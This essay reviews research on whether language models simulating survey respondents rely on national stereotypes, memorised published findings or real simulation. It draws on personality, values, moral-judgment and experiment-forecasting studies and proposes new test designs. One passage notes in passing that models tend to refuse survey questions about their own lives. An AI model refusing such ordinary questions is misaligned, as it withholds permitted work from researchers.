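Psychologists have found many such disagreements in research on national character. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, asked 3,989 people, most of them students, to rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 traits. They compared these ratings with personality scores of actual people, based on self-reports in 30 cultures and reports by acquaintances in 47. Averaged over about 80 raters per culture, the ratings were highly consistent, but they were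 almost unrelated to the measured personalities, with a median correlation across traits of 0.04.

Canadians describe the typical Canadian as agreeable, while Americans describe the typical American as disagreeable. The two stereotypes are nearly opposite (similarity −0.53), yet the two populations' measured personality profiles are alike (0.66). Stereotypes also make countries look more different than they are. German-speaking Swiss rate their typical compatriot 28 points higher on conscientiousness than Indonesians rate theirs, but observers' ratings of real people differ by no more than 8 points between any two cultures. Kajonius and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Personality traits across countries*, likewise found only small differences between 22 countries in an online survey of 130,602 people.

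McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*, repeated the comparison with new raters in 26 countries and found an overall correlation of 0.12. With the same rating form, stereotypes about age groups had correlated with measured differences at 0.74 and stereotypes about men and women at 0.67, so people can evidently judge some groups well, but not nations.

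Critics object that the measured averages may be wrong. A Japanese respondent who rates her own diligence may compare herself with other Japanese people, and if everyone uses their own country as the standard, real differences between countries disappear from the scores. McCrae and colleagues reply that the averages would then be the same everywhere, but they differ between countries, and the differences are consistent across self-reports and reports by others. They also argue that if Canadians and Americans share a standard of comparison, their similar scores mean similar personalities, so at least one of the two opposite stereotypes must be wrong. They admit that these arguments are not definitive, and researchers have directly tested national standards only for conscientiousness, one of the five main traits.

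Language models could easily pick up such beliefs. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) acknowledges that a match with real differences may reflect stereotypes, and calls for more systematic work on the question. A model might also reproduce a stereotype without having read it. *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, a study of Canadian and American tweets, found that beliefs about the two nations resemble the way their people write. A model that imitates the tone of Canadian posts might therefore choose the agreeable answers on a questionnaire, although Canadians who fill it in score much like Americans.

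### A test on questions where the two disagree

Terracciano and colleagues published both stereotype scores and measured scores, so a researcher can look for pairs of countries in which the one with the higher stereotype score has the lower measured score. Both kinds of score average about 50 in the table. The measured scores are ratings of real people by others who know them.

| Trait | Countries | Stereotype | Measured |
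|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | Nigeria / Burkina Faso | 59.3 / 38.6 | 47.8 / 53.1 |
| Extraversion | Serbia / Estonia | 56.8 / 38.1 | 49.3 / 52.1 |
| Openness | Kuwait / Chile | 56.4 / 42.6 | 47.6 / 51.8 |
| Agreeableness | Canada / Czech Republic | 58.6 / 45.2 | 49.9 / 54.2 |
| Conscientiousness | Estonia / Chile | 55.9 / 38.4 | 50.0 / 52.2 |

The researcher would have a model answer a personality questionnaire in the roles of many different Serbians and Estonians. If the simulated Serbians are more extraverted, the model is following the stereotype. If the Estonians are, it is following either published measurements or something about the people described. The prompts should label the ends of the answer scale, because the effect of a misread scale could be mistaken for a stereotype.

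Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the same idea works for all countries together. For each trait, the researcher puts the three sets of country scores on a common scale and fits

model's score = a + b × measured score + c × stereotype score

A large c with b near zero would indicate stereotypes, and the reverse would rule them out as the main source. This works only because the two predictors are almost unrelated. If they correlate at ρ, the variance of the estimates of b and c grows by a factor of

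1 / (1 − ρ²)

When a country's reputation and its survey results correlate at 0.04, the variance inflation factor is practically 1. If they correlated at 0.9, as they might on a topic like trust, the factor would be 5.3, and the researcher would need about five times as many countries for the same precision. Even with unrelated predictors, 30 countries leave a standard error of almost 0.2 for a single trait, so the researcher should combine the results for all 30 traits.

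The stereotype scores describe how people see their own compatriots, but when a model's training text is mostly English, it includes a great deal written by outsiders. The two views agree for Americans and Germans but not for every nation, so the researcher should collect outsiders' beliefs as well. Single questions can also mislead. Allik, Realo and McCrae (2023), in *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, mention an item about enjoying roller coasters that few Filipinos endorsed because roller coasters are rare in the Philippines. A long questionnaire averages out such effects.

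National stereotypes follow patterns that offer another way to check whether a model is drawing on them. McCrae and colleagues report that beliefs about how warm a nation's people are correlate at 0.54 with the country's average temperature, apparently because people take the metaphor literally. Raters also seem to assume that people in rich countries are hardworking. If a model's simulated people were friendlier in warmer countries and more diligent in richer ones, while measured personalities showed no such pattern, the result would be hard to explain except as stereotyping.

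Countries' reputations may be more accurate for values questions, such as those about religion or trust, than for personality. A researcher could ask people in several countries to guess how others answered a value survey, then test the model on the questions where the guesses were furthest off.

### Hofstede's scores as a test

A researcher can make a similar comparison with Hofstede's cultural dimensions, because his official country scores barely match the answers that Gerlach and Eriksson collected with his questionnaire (the correlation for individualism is 0.23). The researcher would have a model answer the questionnaire as people from each country, then compare its scores with both sets of results.

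Suppose the model's individualism scores correlate with the official ones at 0.80, and that it has no other source of information about the respondents. Its expected correlation with the respondents' scores is then

0.80 × 0.23 = 0.18

A result like this would suggest that the model draws on the official scores. A model that simulated the respondents should come closer to their answers than to the official scores. Most of those respondents were students, so the persona prompts should describe students too. Agreement with the official scores would be ambiguous on its own, since it could come from the published table or from a general belief that Americans are individualists.

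Kharchenko and colleagues (2024) tested models on Hofstede's dimensions. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among the studies in which models captured some differences between cultures but stayed close to the cultures that dominate their training text. That pattern doesn't look like recall of published scores, because a model recalling them would reproduce the scores of small countries as well as those of large ones. But a model may have seen some countries' scores far more often than others, which could produce the same pattern.

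### A well-known finding that models missed

In a study of life satisfaction, language models could have used a published result but did not. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, took 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries. They gave four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each person's country and dozens of other facts, such as income, health and religion. The models then predicted the person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary linear regression fitted to 80% of the respondents and tested on the rest.

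The researchers then estimated how satisfaction differs by country after accounting for income, health and the other circumstances. In the real data, the differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. In the models' predictions, most were between −0.5 and +0.5. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru report clearly more satisfaction than Americans in similar circumstances, a Latin American advantage well documented in earlier research. The models predicted no advantage for these countries, or a slight disadvantage.

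Predictions usually vary less than real answers, because a best guess leaves out whatever makes individuals unpredictable. That doesn't explain this result, since the best guess should still be higher for a Mexican than for a comparable American. The models had either not learned the finding or not used it.

Countries' reputations don't explain the errors well either. A model that associated Colombia mainly with poverty and violence might well miss the Latin American advantage, but it should also predict, correctly, that Ethiopians and Zimbabweans are much less satisfied than Americans. Claude instead predicted that people in four sub-Saharan countries were about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more so. It seems to have given the country name little weight once it had a person's income and health. Wang's results don't contradict this, because Wang measured how well models ranked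 whole countries, not how much the name added after accounting for circumstances.

When the researchers told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan countries is usually lower than in most other regions, its predictions for all four countries fell below those for the United States, though by less than the real figures do. Claude could use the finding when it was in the prompt but had not recalled it from training. Asking it directly for average life satisfaction in Ethiopia would show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it. The added sentence also changed the predictions for Latin America, although it didn't mention that region, so supplying a finding about one region can affect the answers for another.

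Another of their experiments shows how a finding can spread in this way. The researchers gave the models fabricated research papers that linked one imaginary experience to higher life satisfaction and another to lower, using pairs such as listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion. They then asked about five further experiences whose descriptions changed gradually from one to the other. The predictions of GPT, Gemma and Llama changed gradually along the series, and the direction reversed when the papers reported the opposite findings. Claude's predictions shifted too little to distinguish them from those in the control conditions.

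If models treat real findings the same way, recall of findings is hard to distinguish from group association. A model that has read high trust figures for Norway and Sweden could extend them to the Faroe Islands without having seen a survey from there. Its answer would rest on published results, but none about the Faroese. In effect, it would be averaging the neighbors, as Wang did, but with less accurate numbers.

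### Larger and newer models

Wang's two models are small, and a larger model could memorize more survey results. Abels and colleagues compared 12 newer models of different sizes, including three versions of GPT 5.4 and two of Gemini 3, on 35 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. Their prompts explained at least the two ends of every answer scale in words, so misread scales are unlikely to explain the results. When the prompt asked for the answers of a typical person from a named country, larger models did not clearly do better than smaller ones.

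The researchers also placed the answers of one model, Gemma 4 31B, on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular their people are and by how much they value self-expression over economic and physical security. When asked to answer as a typical human, the model landed among the Catholic countries of Europe. When told a country, it moved only part of the way toward that country's position. This is consistent with answers that mix the model's default with something it had learned about the country. If the model had recalled the published results exactly, its answers would have matched the country's position, because the map is built from the survey's country averages.

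Abels and colleagues got better results by describing people's values. They turned real respondents' answers to the questions behind the map into sentences, and had the models predict how such people in each country would answer the 35 other questions. For most combinations of model and country, the average predictions were closer to the real averages than when the models were given country names or demographic profiles. The gains were largest for countries that appear less often in training text, such as Ghana.

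Adding nationality to a demographic profile made a large difference, but adding it to a description of someone's values made only a small one. This suggests the country name mostly stands in for values the prompt leaves out. If the prompt gives a Ghanaian respondent's views on God and obedience, the model can base its answers on those views and rely less on what it associates with Ghanaians. However, these prompts contain real survey data from the country, so their success is only weak evidence of what the models had already learned about it. The map is also among the best-known results in the field, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that models may reproduce its associations more easily than less documented ones.

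The lack of an effect of size also does not show that large models draw on the same sources as small ones. A small model might rely on stereotypes and a large one on partly recalled survey results, yet their overall errors could be similar. Running the personality test on the three versions of GPT 5.4 would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the larger versions relied more on published measurements, b should rise with size and c should fall, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

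## What happens when the questions are reworded or new?

Changing the country in a persona prompt tests how a model uses information about a person. Researchers also change the question itself, in two opposite ways, to test whether the answer depends on what the question means.

One test is to reword a question without changing its meaning. The trust question could become "Can you rely on most people, or do you need to be on your guard?" The answers should then stay about the same. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) treats this stability as a condition for drawing any conclusion about a model's values.

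The other way is to change the meaning while keeping nearly all the words. "Most people can be trusted" could become "most of your family can be trusted". Few Colombians choose the original statement, but far more would presumably choose the new one, so a simulated Colombian's answer should change too.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning is a weak test for recall. A capable model can recognize the trust question in other words and return the same published figure. If its answer does change, that is only weak evidence of recall, because models also react to the order and format of the options, as people sometimes do. Changing the question's meaning is more informative. If the simulated Colombian still distrusts nearly everyone, the model may be repeating a stored figure. If the answer moves as far as real Colombians' answers do, the model can't just be repeating the figure for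 the old question.

However, published results cover only the original question, and researchers may guess wrongly how people would answer a version with a different meaning. A test that changes the meaning therefore needs new human answers, preferably to both versions, from the same population and at the same time.

### A correlation of 0.95

The most direct test of this kind concerns moral judgments and builds on an experiment by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* They gave GPT-3.5 a few rated examples and then had it rate 464 short scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server or saving someone from an oncoming car. The scale ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95.

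Dillion and colleagues called this result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on features a model can readily detect in text, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse when intuitions conflicted. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not predict this.

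The scenarios came from published research, so GPT-3.5 might have seen them in training. Dillion and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it had not merely memorized them. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, a review of such experiments, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a text and looked at how it continued. As with guided completion, if the model can't continue a text, that is weak evidence that it never read the text, and even weaker evidence that it didn't know people's ratings.

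### From "shame" to "shave"

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, in each of 30 of these scenarios. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him", which changes the act from a humiliation to a service.

The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the altered scenarios. The instructions warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. The researchers gave the same instructions, along with some rated examples, to four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. They repeated each query ten times.

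People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48. GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Other scenarios produced similar gaps:

| Original → altered scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
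| Taking a shortcut → running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a colleague start a car and missing the start of a concert → of one's own wedding | 2.90 → 1.20 | 2.96 → 3.84 |

The human average changed sign on eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's average never did. The model did respond to some edits, as its rating of the traps shows, but not enough for its average to have the same sign as the human one.

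The next table gives the correlations across all 30 scenarios. The third column shows how well each model's ratings of the original scenarios match people's ratings of the altered ones. This is the score the model would have received on the altered scenarios if it had ignored the edits and repeated its old ratings.

| | Match with people, original | Match with people, altered | Match if the model had repeated its old ratings | Correlation between its own old and new ratings | Average shift in points |
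|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

GPT-4o-mini reached a correlation of 0.53 on the altered scenarios, barely above the 0.52 it would have reached by repeating its answers to the original ones. GPT-3.5 would have done better by repeating its original answers. Llama improved on repetition by 0.09 and Centaur by 0.05, but with only 30 scenarios, such gains could be due to chance.

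Noise in the human ratings can't explain the drop. About 187 people rated each version, and their ratings of an altered scenario typically had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the standard error of an average is

2.2 / √187 ≈ 0.16

which is small compared with the differences between scenarios.

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved about half as far as people's did, though often on different scenarios from those where people's ratings moved. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* is therefore right only about GPT-4o-mini when it says that models gave nearly identical ratings to both versions. After correction for multiple tests, the correlation between old and new ratings wasn't significantly higher for Llama and Centaur than for people. Schröder and colleagues therefore fitted lines that predict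 the new ratings from the old ones. Separate lines for people and for the model fitted significantly better than one common line, both for Llama (p = 0.007) and for Centaur (p = 0.003).

The correlations of 0.99 on the original scenarios are easier to reach than they seem. People considered 14 of these scenarios clearly bad and 16 clearly good, and no average rating fell between −1.96 and 2.40. A program that scored every bad scenario −1 and every good one +1 would also correlate with the human averages at 0.99. A model could therefore do as well just by telling bad acts from good ones, without recalling stored ratings or simulating people.

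A study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that two GPT models' ratings of 60 situations correlated highly with those of 940 people but clearly differed from them in 52 cases. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations, while the human averages took 57 different values.

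### Memory or inattention?

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize by similarity of text rather than meaning. The results fit that conclusion, at least for the two GPT models, but don't show that the models had memorized answers. A model that had never seen the beard scenario might still react to "cut the beard off" and give little weight to the last few words. It might also treat "shave" as a typo, despite the instructions. In either case, it would make the same mistake with a scenario written after its training.

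The experiment contains some evidence against reliance on exact wording. Before altering any meanings, the researchers rewrote all the scenarios in a common form, changing "You see a man lashing his pony" to "Person X lashed his pony". The models still matched people almost perfectly after this change in wording.

A researcher could test whether a model is relying on memory or overlooking changes to the scenarios by writing 30 unpublished scenarios, making an altered copy of each, and giving both versions to people and models. Suppose people's ratings shift by an average of 2.2 points on both the published and the new pairs. If a model's ratings shift by 0.4 points on both, it overlooks the changes whether or not it has seen the scenario before. If they shift by 0.4 points on the published pairs and 1.9 on the new ones, something specific to the published scenarios, most likely memory, is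 limiting the shift.

People misread altered questions too. One original scenario describes someone who drives an hour out of their way to pick up a friend. In the altered version the detour takes a second, yet the average rating fell only from 3.14 to 3.01. Some people may have thought the favor just as kind, and others may have read past the change. For the beard scenario, suppose that attentive readers rate shaving the elder at 1.5 and that a share q of people miss the changed letter and answer as if he were shamed. Then

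1.5 × (1 − q) − 2.94 × q = 0.48

and q is about 23%. Misreading of this kind keeps the human averages closer to the old ones, so it makes the models' failure look smaller than it is. It also complicates the goal. A synthetic respondent that reads every word correctly would be a poor stand-in for a population in which a quarter of people do not.

The more serious objection is that all the models tested are old or derived from old ones. Schröder and colleagues note that language models used to confuse opposites such as "good" and "bad" and that larger models do so less often. No known study has repeated their experiment with 2026 models, so it is unknown whether the failure persists. Rerunning the same 30 scenarios would now be harder to interpret. The paper prints each altered scenario next to people's average rating, and the training data of models trained since August 2025 may include those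 ratings, such as the 0.48 for shaving the elder. A failure would still be informative, but a model that succeeded might be recalling the paper.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of four other models on everyday conflicts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models' judgments were fairly stable under surface edits but changed a good deal when the story was told from another point of view. People may also judge the same conflict differently depending on who tells it, so only human ratings of both versions could show whether the models overreacted.

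In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared human and model ratings of a physician who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher on a six-point scale if the physician reported the fraud. All five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also gave higher ratings for reporting, by 0.62 to 2.61 points.

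People and models differed more in their ratings of the physician's motives. People rated a physician who reported the fraud as no more motivated by a wish to help others (a change of −0.01), but every model rated this motive higher, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also attributed more hostility to the whistleblower (+0.66), while the models' changes ranged from −0.38 to +0.49. So a model's ratings can respond to a change in meaning without changing in the way people's do. Recall of the published averages is an unlikely explanation here, since a model that had recalled them would have left its rating of the wish to help almost unchanged.

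### A model trained on psychology experiments

Training on human behavior might help if ordinary models handle altered questions badly, which was one reason to include Centaur. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in plain language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They kept Llama's parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones (0.15% as many) to make the participants' actual choices more probable.

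They claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". Their main measure is the negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log p(choice made on trial t)

where T is the number of trials and a lower value is better. On participants whom the researchers had held back from training, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama 0.58, and the specialized models that psychologists had built for single experiments 0.56. Centaur therefore gave people's actual choices a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialized models.

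Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a reworded experiment. In a well-known learning task, participants choose spaceships that take them to planets in search of treasure. A later study replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Psych-101 contains only the spaceship version, but Centaur predicted choices in the carpet version better than Llama did (0.51 against 0.63, where lower is better). It also did better than Llama on a task with a third option added and on logical reasoning problems, which the training data had excluded. Centaur passed these tests of generalization, but the carpet test changed only the story, so the results don't show how well Centaur predicts choices when a small edit changes what participants have to do.

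On Schröder and colleagues' altered moral scenarios, Centaur matched people's ratings no better than plain Llama did (0.61 against 0.64). This counts against the broad claim that Centaur can predict human behavior in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, since rating moral scenarios is such an experiment. However, most of Centaur's training data came from other kinds of tasks.

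Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people very badly, because people did not always choose J. Yet Centaur still beat the specialized models on all four tasks, both with the misleading instruction and with no instructions. With only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two.

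Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, offer an explanation. Centaur sees a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, and choices follow patterns that have little to do with the task. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice on 80% of trials. A program that always gives the previous choice a probability of 0.8 would have an NLL of

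−(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.50

compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, without any information about the task.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. That goes somewhat too far, since it predicted people significantly better with the original instructions than under any of the changes. The order to answer J is also an odd test for a model meant to predict other people. The transcript shows that the participant clearly isn't obeying the order, so a sensible human forecaster would also trust the transcript. The stronger result is that Centaur keeps so much of its accuracy when the task is missing.

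This is a serious limitation for surveys, because a persona prompt usually contains no record of the person's earlier answers. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur did worse than the specialized models on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur produce whole sequences of choices by itself. In one task, an option gave a reward 80% of the time, then only 20% of the time from halfway through. People adapt within several trials, but in some runs Centaur kept choosing the same option to the end. Plain Llama behaved more like the learner used for comparison, although it was worse at predicting that learner's next choice. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur produced human-like results by itself in three other tests, so how closely it resembles people seems to depend on the task and on which features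 of behavior are measured.

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that Centaur behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. According to a news report in Science (2025), critics also object that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman reaction times. A questionnaire doesn't test digit recall or reaction time, but such results matter for the claim about "any experiment".

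### Value questions in new words

Researchers have done less of this work with value surveys. The paraphrasing experiments by Jung and colleagues and by Salecha and colleagues suggest that models don't need a questionnaire's official wording, but neither group changed an item's meaning and surveyed people with the new version.

Libovický reworded World Values Survey questions because models tend to refuse questions about their own lives. He dropped those about income, health and personal experience and made others impersonal, for instance by replacing "your life" with "human life". This makes sense when a model answers as itself, but it can change a question's meaning. The survey asks how important God is in the respondent's life, and a person could reasonably call God unimportant in their own life but very important in human life. When the human answers come from the old wording and the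 model's from the new, the rewording may explain part of the difference between them.

A researcher could use the same edit as a test by asking both versions of the question to people and to simulated respondents from the same countries, then comparing how each group's answers change. In a largely secular country, people might well rate God as more important in human life than in their own. If the simulated respondents gave the old national average for both versions, they would probably be answering from the published figure or from the country's reputation for secularism.

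Newly written items avoid the published answers, and a model can produce them quickly. For *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.4 write 4,532 short moral scenarios based on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire's five foundations, which include care and fairness. Each scenario upholds or violates one foundation (10 cases) or combines two different ones (40 cases). Across four settings, such as work and personal relationships, this gives 200 combinations, and the researchers kept the five clearest scenarios for each, 1,000 in all. They then made copies with irrelevant material added. Two experts reviewed 30 of these copies and agreed almost completely that the additions had no bearing on the moral problem.

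Such a set is useful for testing whether distraction changes a model's judgment, but it would have two weaknesses as a test of simulation. Scenarios written by GPT-5.4 are likely to resemble its training data, and therefore other models' training data. Choosing the clearest examples also favors scenarios that are obviously good or bad, which is how a program that gives only two scores could reach a correlation of 0.99.

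### How to build a new set of items

The experiments above suggest how to build a better set of items. The researcher writes the items herself, in groups of three: a base item, a paraphrase and a version in which a small edit changes the meaning. For example, a portrait of someone who chooses jobs by what they pay could be edited to describe someone who chooses friends by what they earn. Some edits should reverse the likely answer, some should shift it slightly and some should leave it unchanged, so that a model can't succeed by moving every answer. Many of the base items should be ones on which people are divided or lukewarm.

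Next she searches the web, catalogues of survey questions and any open training data for the exact sentences, and then for questions that ask the same thing in other words. Software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning can help find the reworded questions, but it can't replace a human reader. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.90 between moral dilemmas and their neutrally worded versions, compared with 0.27 for a random baseline. That is good evidence that the two versions share a subject. But the sentences about shaming and shaving an elder would probably also score high, despite their different meanings, because they differ by one letter.

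The items then need a pretest on people. A small group explains each item in their own words, and the researcher rewrites or drops those that many of them misread. After that, a larger sample answers the items, with each person randomly assigned to one version. If answers have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, as in the moral scenarios, and she wants to know the shift between two versions to within half a point either way, the number of people per version is

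n = 2 × (1.96 × 2.2 / 0.5)² ≈ 149

A set for comparing countries needs that many respondents in each country. Surveying them is the expensive part, and computing can't replace it. As in Wang's study, the correlation between random halves of the sample shows how well a perfect simulation could do.

The items and answers have to stay private until the test is over. If the researcher runs an open model on her own computer, they stay on that computer. With a commercial model, every prompt goes to the developer, so she needs an agreement that the company won't store the prompts or train on them. She should also use other questions to settle the prompt and the answer format before she sends the items.

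Afterwards the researcher publishes the items with the human answers so that others can check the work. She then retires those items, because later models may have been trained on them and a good score would no longer mean much. But she should hold back a random half so that she can test new models on both halves. Since chance alone decided which items became public, a clearly better match to the human answers on the published half would show how much a model had gained from training on the results.

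## Can models predict results they cannot have read?

Researchers can rule out recall of published findings by testing a model on results that others published after its training cutoff, which is cheaper than surveying people on new items. The largest test of this kind used survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as reading a message or reading nothing, and then ask everyone the same question. The treatment effect is the difference between the conditions' average answers.

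### Seventy survey experiments

In a 2026 Nature study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, meaning they had recorded their plans in advance. Together the experiments included 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects.

GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical American, the text that participants in one condition had seen, and the survey question, and it estimated how that person would answer. The researchers simulated a representative sample in each condition and then calculated

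predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

For example, if simulated Americans rate a carbon tax at 3.9 on a seven-point scale after a message about clean air and at 3.5 without it, the predicted effect is 0.4 points.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The correlation in that version was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for the unpublished studies. A model that mainly repeated remembered results should have done much worse on studies it could not have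 read.

As with the moral scenarios, some of a correlation this high may come from getting only the direction right. If real effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, forecasts of +1 for every positive effect and −1 for every negative one correlate with them at

√(2/π) ≈ 0.80

How much this matters depends on how many effects in the archive were positive and how many were negative. If nearly all were positive, knowing the direction would hardly help.

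Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy compares many interventions that aim at the same outcome, such as two dozen messages meant to encourage vaccination. Since most of them shift the outcome in the same direction, a forecaster has to tell the strong ones from the weak ones. GPT-4's correlations were lower on these studies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Noise could explain part of the drop, because when messages have similar effects, chance accounts for more of the measured differences between them. If only half of the variation in measured effects is real, even a perfect forecaster gets a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71.

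GPT-4 was worse at predicting how large effects would be. According to the article from QUT, it estimated them at about twice their real size. Doubling every effect leaves the correlation unchanged, but it would badly mislead someone planning a study. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups 80% of the time, a researcher needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people in each group. If the model predicts d = 0.4, she recruits 98 per group. If the real effect is 0.2, she needed 392, and her study has only a 29% chance of detecting it.

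The exaggeration might arise because a simulated respondent takes in every word of a message that real people skim. It might also come from the research literature, since journals have tended to favor large effects. In the first case GPT-4 would be simulating people, and in the second it would be drawing on past findings, so the exaggeration doesn't show which it was doing.

Predicting a treatment effect is also a different task from matching a country's average values, so success with experiments is little reason to trust a silicon sample's averages. A treatment effect is the difference between two conditions, and any error they share cancels out. In Wang's study of European countries, Qwen's estimates were too high on average in all 30 countries. A model with that error could still predict effects perfectly if the error was the same with and without the message. Conversely, a model could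 reproduce exactly the published share of Norwegians who trust most people, yet fail to predict whether a story about a returned wallet would change their minds.

### Forecasting without simulating anyone

New experiments often apply a familiar technique to a new topic. Political scientists have repeatedly tested whether people move toward a policy after learning that their own party supports it. A model that has read those studies can predict the outcome for a policy that no study has covered, without reasoning as a member of either party. This is neither recall of a published finding, because no figure exists for the new policy, nor simulation, because the model doesn't use the described person's circumstances.

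In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast the effects found in economic studies directly, without simulating respondents. She gave them the studies' preregistered plans but no web access. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials, and their results first became public in 2026, after the models' reported cutoffs. Screening left 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May.

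Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is 0.8 points. The error is small partly because most real effects were small. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error, which penalizes large misses more heavily, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that forecast.

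For each effect, the models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the results fell within these ranges. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict. Forecasts were more accurate when study plans were longer, perhaps because longer plans describe the treatment in more detail. Some plans also report pilot results, and Vivalt had a model check for these when a forecast matched a result almost exactly.

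These forecasts did not show GPT-4's large exaggeration of effects. In Vivalt's comparison of forecasts with reported effects, the line of best fit had a slope of 0.86 for Astra and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5, where a slope of 1 would mean that reported effects rise one-for-one with forecasts. Direct forecasting may avoid the problem, or newer models may no longer have it. The second explanation is plausible. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 more recent models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared. Most of these were failures that newer models no longer show.

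Models' ability to forecast experiments can change just as quickly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had two models forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts together.

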